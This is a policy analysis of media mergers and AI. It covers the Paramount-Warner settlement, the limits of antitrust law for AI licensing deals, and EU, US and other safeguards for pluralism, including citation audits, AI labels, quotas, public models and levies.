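Near the start of their complaint, the states wrote that competition determines "the breadth of voices and viewpoints that reach the public", and they later predicted that cable viewers would get fewer of them. But they did not claim a market for news, and their legal case rested on prices, quality and the number of films and programmes. Even the Center for American Progress (2026), which opposed the merger, presented the threat to press freedom as beyond its antitrust concerns. In the public text of the complaint, the states make no claim about AI.

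### What the states got

The states had a strong position at first. A federal court temporarily halted the merger on July 20, according to the California Attorney General's *Quiet on the Set!* (2026). Days later Paramount agreed to wait until June 2027 or a court ruling, as the office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Deal Halting Warner Bros./ Paramount Merger*. Waiting was expensive because Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders $7 million for every day after September 30, or about $1.7 billion for the 243 days from October through May.

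The states settled on September 21, although Grantham-Philips and Sisak (2026) report in *States settle lawsuit over Paramount-Warner merger* that Bonta and others still thought the companies should not merge. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the federal government's absence had left the states with "one arm tied behind our backs". The Writers Guild dropped its own lawsuit the same day, saying it could not afford to continue alone. The court approved the consent decree on September 30, and the merger closed on October 6. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros* that the combined company is called Skydance.

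A summary by NAAG, the attorneys general's national association, and the Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips and Sisak give the main terms:

- The company must release 30 films a year for two years and then 32 a year for three. If it falls short, it must give up Miramax, a smaller studio, and pay $30 million for each missing film.
- It must spend at least $1.5 billion more on film production in the United States over five years.
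- For five years it must negotiate separately with cable companies over the former Paramount channels and the former Warner channels.
- It must set up a News Editorial Independence Board for CBS News and CNN.
- It must put $47.5 million towards training and career development for workers who lose their jobs, and keep the free streaming service Pluto TV or an equivalent.

An enforceable film quota is better than a promise. In 2023, Warner's chief executive said the studio would make 16 films that year and more than 20 the next, but it released 11 and then nine. However, the California Attorney General warned in the complaint that Paramount could keep a promise of 30 films and still lower their quality.

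Neither account mentions any terms about AI, and AI makes that warning more serious. A company one film short of its quota in December would save money by making any film for less than $30 million, and it would keep Miramax. Unless the quota sets a minimum budget or standard, the company could meet it with a cheap AI-generated film. The extra production spending discourages this, but it averages less than $10 million for each of the 156 films the quota requires.

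Separate cable negotiations also offer less protection than separate ownership would. If a cable company refuses to pay for MTV and drops it, some viewers will switch to TNT or another former Warner channel. Those viewers used to go to a rival, but now the same company owns both channels, so it loses less money in a blackout and can hold out longer.

### A board without power

Paramount's own directors choose all five members of the board that is supposed to protect CNN and CBS News from the company's owners and shareholders, according to *Can Paramount's CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?* (Katz, 2026). The shareholders include state investment funds from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which were due to contribute $24 billion and hold 38.5% of the non-voting shares.

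The board can monitor the newsrooms but cannot give orders. Sharyn Alfonsi writes in *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark* that it has no say over who runs CBS News or CNN or over any editorial decision, and that it reports to the company's chief compliance officer. Alfonsi is not a neutral observer, since she was a correspondent on CBS's *60 Minutes* and says the network delayed one of her stories for political reasons and later did not renew her contract. She says Weinstein, the ombudsman, never contacted her about it. She would prefer a board with binding powers, like the committee that News Corporation accepted when it bought the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007.

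A stronger board would create a different problem if a court had to enforce its decisions, because the state could then interfere in the news. In *The CNN “independence board” is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare*, Freedom of the Press Foundation asks how attorneys general could hold Paramount accountable for the board's work without interfering themselves, and what their successors might do with that power. The *Journal*'s committee avoids this problem because it came from an agreement between buyer and seller, not a state lawsuit.

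Selling CNN would also have avoided it, since nobody would have needed to supervise CNN's stories. Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and Minnesota pushed for a sale but failed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Done and dusted*. Tong wanted CNN to become a separate company, as MSNBC had when Comcast spun off its cable channels. One of Paramount's lawyers said CNN would be healthier inside the merged company, while Tong expected the merged company's $78 billion of debt to lead to job cuts. A small independent CNN might well have had to cut jobs too, but its owner would not also have controlled CBS News.

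Ellison says corporate executives will stay out of editorial decisions. When asked about the two newsrooms two days after the merger closed, he said it was a conversation for "Mark" and "Bari" (Knapp, 2026, *David Ellison Insists Corporate Will Stay Out of Editorial Decisions*). He installed Bari Weiss as editor in chief of CBS News. An owner who chooses the editors doesn't need to give them orders, and the board has no power over that choice. It also has no power over which AI system is chosen for both newsrooms or what standing instructions the system follows.

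### When a label or studio buys into AI

Merger law works best when two competitors combine. If a record label bought a song generator, the concentration index might not change, because the two companies sell different things.

Regulators would instead have to show that the label would have both the ability and the incentive to use the generator to hurt competitors. The label might refuse to license its recordings to other generators, or make its generator favour its own artists. Such cases are hard to win. The Justice Department lost its 2017 suit to stop AT&T, a television distributor, from buying Time Warner, which owned CNN and HBO.

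Many investments are too small for companies to have to report them to regulators in advance. In 2026, companies generally had to report a purchase of shares or assets only if it was worth more than $133.9 million. Google DeepMind's $75 million partnership with the film studio A24 would fall below that threshold even if Google had spent it all on shares. Regulators may challenge a smaller deal, but they have to find out about it first. Small stakes that give the investor no influence are often exempt from reporting too, and so are non-voting shares.

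A technology company can also acquire much of another firm's staff and technology without buying the firm. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it. A studio could do the same with a small developer of AI video models, which would still exist legally but no longer compete.

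AI may also make ordinary mergers easier to defend. Merging companies often argue that new competitors will keep them in check. The states replied that making a blockbuster takes sound stages, large-scale visual effects, famous franchises and relationships with cinemas across the country. Future defendants will surely argue that AI could soon make the effects and sets much cheaper. But AI does little to help a newcomer obtain famous franchises or get its films into cinemas. Courts should therefore ask whether a newcomer can reach an audience, not just whether it can make a film.

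How regulators define the market affects how much two merging companies appear to overlap. The Justice Department decided that YouTube and TikTok were not close substitutes for subscription streaming. By that reasoning, a merger between a studio's streaming service and an app offering free AI-generated dramas would involve little overlap, even if the two competed for the same viewers' time.

### Testing an exclusive licence

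Suppose a label owns 40% of the recordings people listen to and signs a ten-year deal to license them for AI training to only one song generator, which has 60% of paying users. Nobody has announced a deal like this. Suno has agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe.

The deal might count as a merger, because an exclusive licence can be close enough to a sale that the companies must report it. Otherwise, a challenger would probably use the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court would first define the market by asking whether a company that controlled all recordings available for training could profitably raise its fees by, say, 5%. If developers would switch to old recordings out of copyright or pay musicians to record new ones, the market is wider than the labels' catalogues and the label's share of it is below 40%.

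The court would then look at what other generators lose. They can still license the remaining 60%, so their loss depends largely on how much worse their songs are without the label's recordings. The invented figures below show annual profits before anyone pays for this licence.

| | Leading generator | All rivals together |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can license the catalogue | $200 million | $120 million |
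| Only the leading generator can | $300 million | $40 million |

The rivals would together pay up to $80 million for access, the amount they would lose without it. The leading generator would pay up to $100 million extra to keep them out. If it offers $90 million, the label earns $10 million more than it could from the rivals, and the generator also gains $10 million. The generator has the same recordings either way, so exclusivity doesn't make its songs better. Its extra profit comes from customers who no longer have a good alternative, and it may raise its prices.

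If rivals can make songs nearly as good without the label, the label may earn more by licensing everyone. Suppose the rivals' profits would fall only to $110 million and the leader's would rise only to $205 million. The leader would then pay up to $5 million for exclusivity, while the rivals would pay up to $10 million for access. Suno's launch of v6 without Universal or Sony suggests that this case applies, but the labels' claim that v6 benefits from copied recordings makes that uncertain.

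The companies could still defend the deal. The generator might argue that it won't build a costly system for tracking which artists influenced each song if competitors can profit from the same catalogue. The court would ask whether a shorter deal, perhaps for one year, would be enough to get the system built, and whether rivals could bid when the deal expired. A ten-year deal would be very hard to justify in a business where Suno has already replaced its models once.

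A clause requiring the generator to refuse requests for protest songs would be harder to challenge in this way, because it might leave prices and the number of songs unchanged. A lawyer could argue that the clause lowers quality, but would need to show that this resulted from a loss of competition. If the label had refused to license those songs to anyone, there would be no exclusive deal to challenge.

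### Why musicians can't simply team up

A label that owns 12,000 recordings can set one price for all of them. If a thousand musicians with 12 recordings each agreed on a price, they could be breaking the law against price-fixing, even though an AI developer would be licensing the same number of recordings. Competition law treats a company as one decision-maker and independent owners as competitors. This gives small owners a reason to sell to large ones, which would increase the concentration the law is meant to limit.

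Music is a partial exception. ASCAP and BMI, American societies that license songs for composers and publishers, each offer a single licence to everything their members have written. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to treat this as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because a licence to millions of songs is a different product from a licence to one. Both societies have operated under consent decrees since 1941. The decrees let members license their songs individually, and a judge sets the fee if a society and a customer cannot agree.

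Independent musicians could try a similar collective licence for AI training. It would be easier to defend if each musician stayed free to make separate deals and developers could choose which musicians to include. But a group that cannot withhold its members' music has much less bargaining power than Universal. If it could withhold the music, it might gain similar power, and small developers would then have to pay whatever it asked.

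### Growth without a merger

If a market has five song generators, each with 20% of users, and two of them merge, the concentration index rises from 2,000 to 2,800, and a court would presume the merger illegal. If instead one generator becomes so popular that its share rises to 60% while each of the others falls to 10%, the index reaches 4,000, equivalent to two and a half equal-sized companies, but there is no merger for regulators to review.

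American law allows a company to become dominant by making a better product, but forbids it from using unfair means to gain or keep that position. Proving a violation takes years. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the payments that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected a monopoly. In September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. While the case was underway, Google introduced AI Overviews, which puts its own summaries above publishers' links. Google did not need a merger to do this, and the ban on exclusive deals does not prevent it.

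Merger law also does not apply when an owner changes the politics of a newspaper he has owned for years, or when an AI developer rewrites its model's instructions, because neither change involves an acquisition.

Merger law also does not stop competing studios from renting the same model. Companies can break antitrust law by sharing an algorithm, as the Justice Department alleged in 2024 when it sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents. But that case was about prices. Studios that separately choose the same script-writing model have not agreed to anything, even if their scripts all end up with the same details, such as a festival in every village.

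## Safeguards outside competition law

Governments have other tools where competition law doesn't apply. They developed most of these for newspapers and broadcasters. Some have a long record, while those aimed at AI are new or untried.

### Judging mergers by their effect on opinion

The European Media Freedom Act tells EU countries to judge media mergers by their effect on pluralism and editorial independence, separately from their effect on competition. Under Article 22, which has applied since August 8, 2025, reviewers consider how a merger would affect public opinion, what protects the newsrooms from interference, and whether the companies could survive without merging. *Media mergers*, a guide by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that companies must give advance notice and that a media regulator must carry out the review or play a substantial part in it. A European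 reviewer could have asked how common ownership of CNN and CBS News would affect viewpoints, an effect that the American states suing Paramount left out of their legal claims.

By May 2026, nine of the 27 EU members had not drafted a law to carry out Article 22 and another ten had only a draft, according to the country list in CMPF's *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (2026), a survey by a research centre in Italy. In March, France's top administrative court refused to make the French government act.

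The first big test came in Hungary in October 2025, when Indamedia, a media group close to Viktor Orbán's government, bought Ringier Hungary, which publishes *Blikk*, the country's most-read tabloid. The two companies' combined turnover was below the 20 billion forint threshold for requiring the competition authority's approval, and Hungary's Media Council declined to review the deal. Mertek's *Monitoring the implementation of the European Media Freedom Act* (2026) argues that the Hungarian regulator should have investigated.

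The European Board for Media Services, in which the national regulators sit, issued an opinion on Indamedia's purchase of Ringier Hungary on its own initiative. It concluded that the purchase could reduce the number of competing views and that Hungarian law did too little to protect editors (Media Board, *Acquisition of Ringier Hungary by Indamedia poses risks to media pluralism*, 2026). But the opinion came more than five months after the sale and was not binding. Wolters Kluwer's *When the EMFA Meets the EUMR* points out that once a sale is complete, the Board's opinion can't lead to any binding measure against it.

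In Belgium, the newspaper group Rossel bought its rival IPM, which gave it full or joint ownership of every French-language printed daily in the country. Belgium had no procedure for an Article 22 review, so its media regulator turned to the Board. The Board warned of a near-monopoly but decided the case was "essentially national in nature" and gave no formal opinion, according to CMPF. The Belgian competition authority then approved the merger with light conditions. The Board may intervene only when a merger is likely to affect the EU's internal market, so a merger that leaves readers in a small language area with no competing owners may not meet the test.

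German regulators reviewed the takeover of the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1 by MFE, the company that grew out of Silvio Berlusconi's Mediaset. They cleared it on December 11, 2025, according to Hengeler Mueller, the law firm that represented MFE, mainly because it did not change ProSieben's market position or add to its existing influence on German opinion. This reasoning helps prevent one owner from collecting many outlets, but it is little use against an owner who buys one large outlet and changes its politics. An outlet's politics can change without its audience growing, as happened when Sinclair moved its new stations to the right.

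Ferrari (2026), in *Recent European media merger reviews show watchdogs looking beyond market power*, sees the German and Belgian cases as the start of a shift towards regulators assessing power over public opinion. So far, the cases show that regulators are willing to consider this power, but not that it changes their decisions.

Article 22 also applies only to mergers, so it doesn't cover a newspaper renting a model from Google or a studio signing an exclusive licence. The Act covers programmes and press publications for which somebody takes editorial responsibility, which excludes games and probably companies that only rent out a video model. Austria's new rules may go further. Mondaq expects them to cover more deals by digital platforms, including some purchases of businesses outside the media, and they let the authorities block a merger on pluralism grounds alone. Seipp, Helberger and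 colleagues (2024), in *Between the cracks*, identify a wider gap. European law treats platforms mainly as gatekeepers between publishers and readers, although newsrooms increasingly depend on the same companies for AI and other infrastructure.

### Auditing what AI systems cite

An AI answer system could narrow the range of news people see without any change of ownership. Dragomir proposes that regulators measure this regularly and sorts the information they need into three tiers.

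| Tier | What it contains | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI systems people use for news; sources they cite; publishers with licences; blocked crawlers; lost traffic | Observe it now |
| 2 | Ownership; partnerships; dependence on cloud companies and models; government purchases of AI | Observe part of it |
| 3 | Full training data; internal rules for a model's answers; confidential contracts | Obtain it only with new disclosure and audit powers |

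Dragomir advises regulators to start with the first tier instead of waiting for access to the third. An auditor would regularly ask each major AI system the same questions in every national language, on nine subjects including elections, courts, local government and minority communities. For each answer, the auditor would record whether it cites sources, what kind they are, whether any are local, and whether the links work. Publishers would answer a confidential yearly survey about their licences and traffic. Regulators would publish only totals, so that companies could keep their contract prices secret.

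The number of questions matters. Suppose 20% of a system's answers cite a local outlet one year and 15% the next. To have an 80% chance of telling that fall from random variation, at the usual 5% standard, an auditor needs about 900 answers in each round:

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 902

That is 100 questions on each of the nine subjects for every system and language, which a small team could manage with software. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, so questions about the same scandal would provide less information.

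Carragher and Carley demonstrated that outsiders can measure citations across dozens of countries, but nobody has shown that publishing such figures makes AI companies cite more widely. A company might learn to recognise the test questions, or add a link to a local paper that hardly anyone clicks. Auditors can make cheating harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them every year.

Regulators already have some of the powers they would need for the second tier. The Media Freedom Act (EUR-Lex) requires that they be able to request relevant data from any company likely to hold it, but only for their tasks under the same part of the Act. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, which they could use to study which AI-generated dramas TikTok recommends. Dragomir's questions about news would not cover that subject.

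An audit could become a tool of control if a government decides which sources a balanced answer should contain. Dragomir acknowledges this risk and wants the auditing body to be independent, its methods public and its decisions open to appeal. He also opposes any official list of approved media.

### Labels for AI-generated work

Labels address the simpler harm of audiences not knowing what they are looking at. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, requires companies that provide generative models to mark the models' output in a form that software can detect. A later amendment gave systems already on the market a few extra months to comply with this requirement. Article 50 also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. If the deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the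 work, such as in a film's credits.

Even if Article 50 of the EU AI Act applied in the United States, it would do little about the undisclosed AI writing that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers. It requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers could claim this exemption for nearly everything they print.

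China's rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require more of platforms. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, and put another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label, and if they find other traces of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. An official could use that last category to discredit a genuine video of a protest. Users may also ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. These records help the authorities trace satirists as well as fraudsters.

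Chaimanowong (2026) notes in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that a screenshot or a small edit can remove some of the marks that identify media as AI-generated, and that detectors often fail on the output of unfamiliar models. People who run open-weight models themselves can leave the marks out.

Labelling news as AI-generated changes some of the judgements people make about it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed almost 5,000 British and American adults news headlines, some with a label saying that AI had written them. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, regardless of whether the headlines were true or whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". This suggests that labels would slightly reduce the audience for good AI-assisted reporting as well as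 bad.

Labels seem to be less effective against persuasion. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on policy. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten points, and the effect was about the same whether they were attributed to an AI, a human expert or no one. Readers presumably judged the arguments on their content. A label also doesn't show who owns the model or what instructions it follows, which a voter would need to know about a slanted chatbot.

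### Quotas

Quotas reserve part of a schedule or catalogue for works that cheaper ones might otherwise crowd out. EU law requires streaming services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to display them prominently. A film qualifies if its makers are mainly authors and workers living in Europe and European producers control the production. The rule sets no minimum number of makers, so a drama that two people in Lyon generated with AI in a week would probably count.

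That makes the quota cheap to fill. Suppose a service has 10,000 titles, of which 2,500 are European. It needs 715 more European titles to reach 30%:

(2,500 + 715) / (10,000 + 715) ≈ 30%

A 100-minute drama reportedly costs $3,000 to make in Hangzhou, so 700 of them would cost about $2.1 million, less than a single ordinary film. A streaming service that filled its quota of European works with films this cheap would still have to show European works prominently, but it could choose which ones. A minimum budget would close this loophole, but it would also exclude filmmakers with little money, whom cheap production helps.

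Under Canada's traditional test for songs on the radio, a song generally qualifies as Canadian if it meets two of four conditions: a Canadian composed the music, a Canadian wrote the lyrics, the main performer is Canadian, and the performance took place or was recorded in Canada. If Telisha Jones were Canadian, "Let Go, Let God" would meet the lyrics condition. Suno generated the music, and a regulator would have to decide whether the virtual singer Xania Monet has a nationality. A quota for human-made work could similarly require people to fill, say, three of the four roles, but someone would have to verify this, and AI use is hard to detect in lyrics.

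The record of older quotas is mixed. Since the 1990s, French radio stations have had to fill about 40% of their popular music with songs in French. Some stations met the target by repeating a few hits, so in 2016 parliament limited how far a station's ten most-played French songs could count toward it. In 2006, South Korea halved the number of days on which cinemas had to show Korean films. The Korean share of admissions fell from about 64% that year to 42% in 2008, but was back above 50% by 2011. The quota may have helped to build the industry, but by then Korean films no longer needed the full quota.

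A quota also needs an official definition of what belongs to a culture, and a nationalist government could write it to exclude minorities. If the definition relied on settings and symbols, AI-generated stories could easily meet it. The model that Rettberg and Wigers tested readily produced fjords and forest spirits but had trouble with plots that Norwegians would recognise.

### Public media and public models

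A public broadcaster can pay for reporting that a commercial owner would cut, and it gives people a news source that no media company can buy. In 2009 James Curran and colleagues found that people in Denmark and Finland, where public broadcasters are strong, knew more about public affairs than Americans did. A comparison of a few countries can't show that the broadcasters caused the difference.

Public ownership protects media from private capture but leaves them very vulnerable to capture by the state. In Besley and Prat's model, politicians must pay each outlet to stay silent. If they appoint the public broadcaster's director, they can silence it for almost nothing. The Media Freedom Act therefore requires open procedures for appointing directors, lets directors challenge a dismissal in court, and promises public media "adequate, sustainable and predictable financial resources".

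Dragomir and Detreköi, in *Media Capture Monitoring Report*, found public media open to political influence in several EU countries in 2024, with Hungary the most extreme case. A broadcaster unsure of next year's budget has a reason to avoid offending ministers. In October 2026, the Czech government of the billionaire Andrej Babiš held an overnight vote on public media funding after a debate so short that journalists' unions protested, according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Czechia* (2026).

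Publicly funded AI models apply the same idea to training. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of its data not in English. They also published its training data and methods. A studio writing about the Bengal famine could check which sources such a model had learned from, and a university in Kolkata could add missing memoirs. A government could still slant a public model, but outsiders would be more likely to find out than with a closed one.

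A public model may not attract many users. Most people use the model already built into their phone or search engine, and a public model would have to keep up with companies that spend far more. It could still be useful to broadcasters, schools and small studios that choose their tools deliberately. It would add variety only if its developers also changed the post-training that pushes other models towards similar stories.

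### Collective licences and levies

Unlike large catalogue owners, most small ones can't bargain with AI companies individually. A collective licence lets many of them negotiate together, and governments can exempt it from the price-fixing rules that worry American musicians. The Nordic countries have long used an extended version, in which a society that represents enough of a profession can also license the work of non-members, who may opt out. Danish publishers, most of them too small to interest OpenAI on their own, formed a joint organisation in 2021 to negotiate with technology companies.

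Sharing out the money is harder. The stock-image company Shutterstock licenses its collection to AI developers and pays contributors roughly in proportion to how much they supplied. Suppose a fund splits $10 million equally among one million human-made songs, so each earns $10. If somebody uploads nine million generated tracks and the fund can't distinguish them from the human-made songs, each song earns $1 and the uploader collects $9 million. The fund therefore needs either a reliable way to detect generated tracks or a different rule for dividing the money.

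Economists have a rule that is fairer in principle, which pays each owner the average amount that their works add to the model's value. Suppose a song generator trained on label A's recordings would be worth $60 million, one trained on label B's $40 million, and one trained on both $80 million. A adds $60 million if its recordings are added first and $40 million if they are added second, so it gets $50 million. B adds $40 million or $20 million, so it gets $30 million. But this method needs a separate model for every combination of owners, and 20 owners have more than a million combinations. Researchers have found shortcuts, but Chaimanowong considers the method practical only for sharing money among a few major suppliers, which would leave out the people a collective licence is for.

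Under a levy, AI companies would pay a share of their revenue into a public fund for journalism or the arts, and no one would have to measure how much each person's work influenced a model. The rationale is that the companies profit from a common stock of human work. Dragomir accepts this reasoning but lists serious risks, including bureaucracy and capture. A government that decides which newsrooms receive the money could use it to reward its allies.

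### Paying for what AI doesn't make

Chaimanowong's own proposal, published in April 2026, is for platforms to pay creators without trying to detect AI at all. In his model, a work earns more when its kind is scarce compared with the demand for it:

revenue per work = (share of audience / share of works)^α

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much scarcity matters, and the formula leaves out the platform's commission. Suppose α is 0.5, and 25% of the audience wants folk tales and 75% wants crime stories, but everyone uses an AI model that produces 5% folk tales and 95% crime stories. A folk tale then earns √(25/5), or 2.24, and a crime story earns √(75/95), or 0.89.

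The folk tale is worth two and a half times as much, but a person might still not write it. If writing one takes time and effort worth 1.5, the writer is left with 0.74. Using the AI takes no time or effort and earns 0.96 on average. If the platform adds a bonus of 0.3 for every folk tale, whether a person or an AI made it, the writer's profit rises to 1.04. The AI user gets the bonus only one time in 20 and expects 0.97. Writing by hand is then the better choice, at least until enough people do it that folk tales stop being scarce.

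Chaimanowong shows that a scheme of this kind can increase both the platform's profit and the amount of human work, because audiences who find what they like stay longer. The result assumes that AI users accept whatever the AI produces. Real users can ask for a folk tale, and if they do, they collect the full bonus every time and the writer is no better off than before. The payment would still attract more folk tales, which has some value to the audience, but they might all feature the same clockmaker. No platform's data yet support Chaimanowong's model.

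### Letting users choose

Deezer plans a switch that lets listeners hide AI music, and governments can require similar choices. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. From May 8, 2027, the Media Freedom Act will require makers of televisions and similar devices to let people rearrange the media services on them. Many devices already allow this, according to informitv.

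Asking users to choose a provider from a list is the remedy with the least risk of censorship, but the evidence suggests that it changes little by itself. In a 2025 study, Hunt Allcott and colleagues made American users of Google choose a search engine from a list, and Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Experience with Bing had a bigger effect. About a third of the people whom the researchers paid to use it for two weeks kept it. A chatbot with different politics or better sources may face the same problem, since people who have never tried it have no reason to pick it.

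A different feed is not always better. When Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 American election, people spent less time on the apps and saw a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes hardly changed in three months. People might also choose an assistant that agrees with them, just as the viewers in Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation chose channels that agreed with them.

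### Pluralism as a pretext

A government with the power to promote diversity of opinion can also use it to decide which opinions are overrepresented. Hungary is an example. In 2011, its Media Council blocked a merger of the Hungarian businesses of Ringier and Axel Springer. The companies won approval in 2014 after selling a group of titles that included *Népszabadság*, the leading left-wing daily. The buyer closed the paper in 2016, and weeks later a company linked to an ally of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán bought the publisher. In 2018, more than 400 pro-government outlets joined a single foundation. The government exempted that merger from review by declaring it to be of national strategic importance.

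The original merger might have harmed pluralism, and a fair regulator could also have blocked it. But the same law produced opposite results for the government's critics and its allies. Hungarian law also makes the Media Council's opinion binding on the competition authority, a power that looks good on paper to anyone who wants merger decisions to consider pluralism.

American courts have limited the state's power to interfere with editorial choices. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspaper attacks, because it interfered with editors' choices about what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court reasoned that a platform's choice of posts for its feed can also be protected expression, and that a government may not interfere just to achieve a better balance of views. A law requiring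 OpenAI to cite a wider range of newspapers, or Spotify to recommend more human singers, would be open to challenge under these rulings.

The limits are less clear for AI. The Supreme Court left open how it would treat a feed that only follows users' behaviour. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Courts are more likely to uphold label requirements than quotas, because American law lets governments require some businesses to disclose plain facts. A compulsory label on political satire would be harder to defend.

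Supporters of intervention reply that rules can deal with structure and leave content alone. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations, because its purpose was to stop the companies from shutting out competitors, whatever the stations broadcast. Ownership limits also apply regardless of content, as would a ban on apps owning the dramas they recommend. In *Institutionalising platform dependence*, van Drunen (2026) calls for bolder structural measures because the Media Freedom Act may strengthen platforms' power over journalism. The Act gives news organisations special protection when platforms moderate their work, but it relies on the platforms to carry out the procedure.

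Structural rules are harder to abuse because they leave officials with fewer decisions, but they can still be abused, as the 2018 exemption shows. They also can't solve every problem. An ownership limit, for example, would not make a chatbot cite a Bengali newspaper.

Another safeguard is to have independent bodies make the decisions. Ireland is drafting a law to move media mergers from a minister to its regulator. In Britain a minister still starts the process, and in November 2026 the culture secretary said she would intervene in Sky's £1.6 billion purchase of ITV's broadcasting business, according to Law360's *Gov't To Probe Sky's £1.6B ITV Buy Over Public Interest*. But legal independence is easy to undermine. Hungary's Media Council was independent by law, yet all its members owed their nine-year terms to Orbán's majority in parliament. The Media Board has also stressed the importance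 of independence for such bodies in a statement on the Slovak media regulator.

The Board spreads this risk across countries. It needs a two-thirds majority to act, or 18 of 27 votes, so one captured regulator can't control it, though ten could block it.

Captured regulators are also hard to repair. On December 3, 2026, Hungary's new government proposed ending the terms of the competition authority's president and the vice-president who heads its decision-making council. Cseres (2026), in *A rendszerváltásnak a Gazdasági Versenyhivatalig is el kell érnie*, argues that the authority stayed formally independent under Orbán while politics pushed competition policy aside. But she warns that removing the head of the council raises problems under EU law, and that new leaders alone won't make the authority independent. If a new government may dismiss regulators because the previous one appointed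 them, later governments may do the same.

Courts provide a further check because they can overrule a government that invokes pluralism. CMPF recounts that the EU's highest court ruled against an Italian pluralism law in a dispute between the media companies Vivendi and Mediaset, because the law unduly restricted companies' freedom to do business across borders. The case also shows that judges may overrule governments to protect investors. Rulings can also come too late, since a newspaper that wins after four years may already have lost its readers.

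| Safeguard | Layer and harm | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralism reviews of mergers | Ownership: too much influence over opinion | A few cases since 2025, with uneven results | Late, weak or captured regulators |
| Citation audits | Interfaces: news from too few sources | Researchers can measure citations; effect on AI companies untested | Gaming; official lists of trusted media |
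| AI labels | Interfaces: audiences misled about a work's origin | Less trust in labelled headlines; little effect on persuasion | Evasion; false labels on genuine material |
| Cultural quotas | Distribution: local or human-made work crowded out | Mixed results in radio and cinema | Cheap works that fill the quota; official definitions of culture |
| Public service media | News production: too little original reporting | Better-informed publics in some countries, but cause unproven | Government control of money and appointments |
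| Public AI models | Models and training data: dependence on a few developers | Working models exist; effect on variety unknown | Few users; state influence |
| Collective licences and levies | Training data: small owners unpaid | Long use in music; little experience with AI | Payment for sheer volume; political control of funds |
| Payments for scarce kinds of work | Distribution: flooded genres and neglected tastes | One theoretical model | AI users who make scarce works on request |
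| User choice | Interfaces: dependence on one app or assistant | Small effects from choice screens | Few people switch; some choose only views they share |
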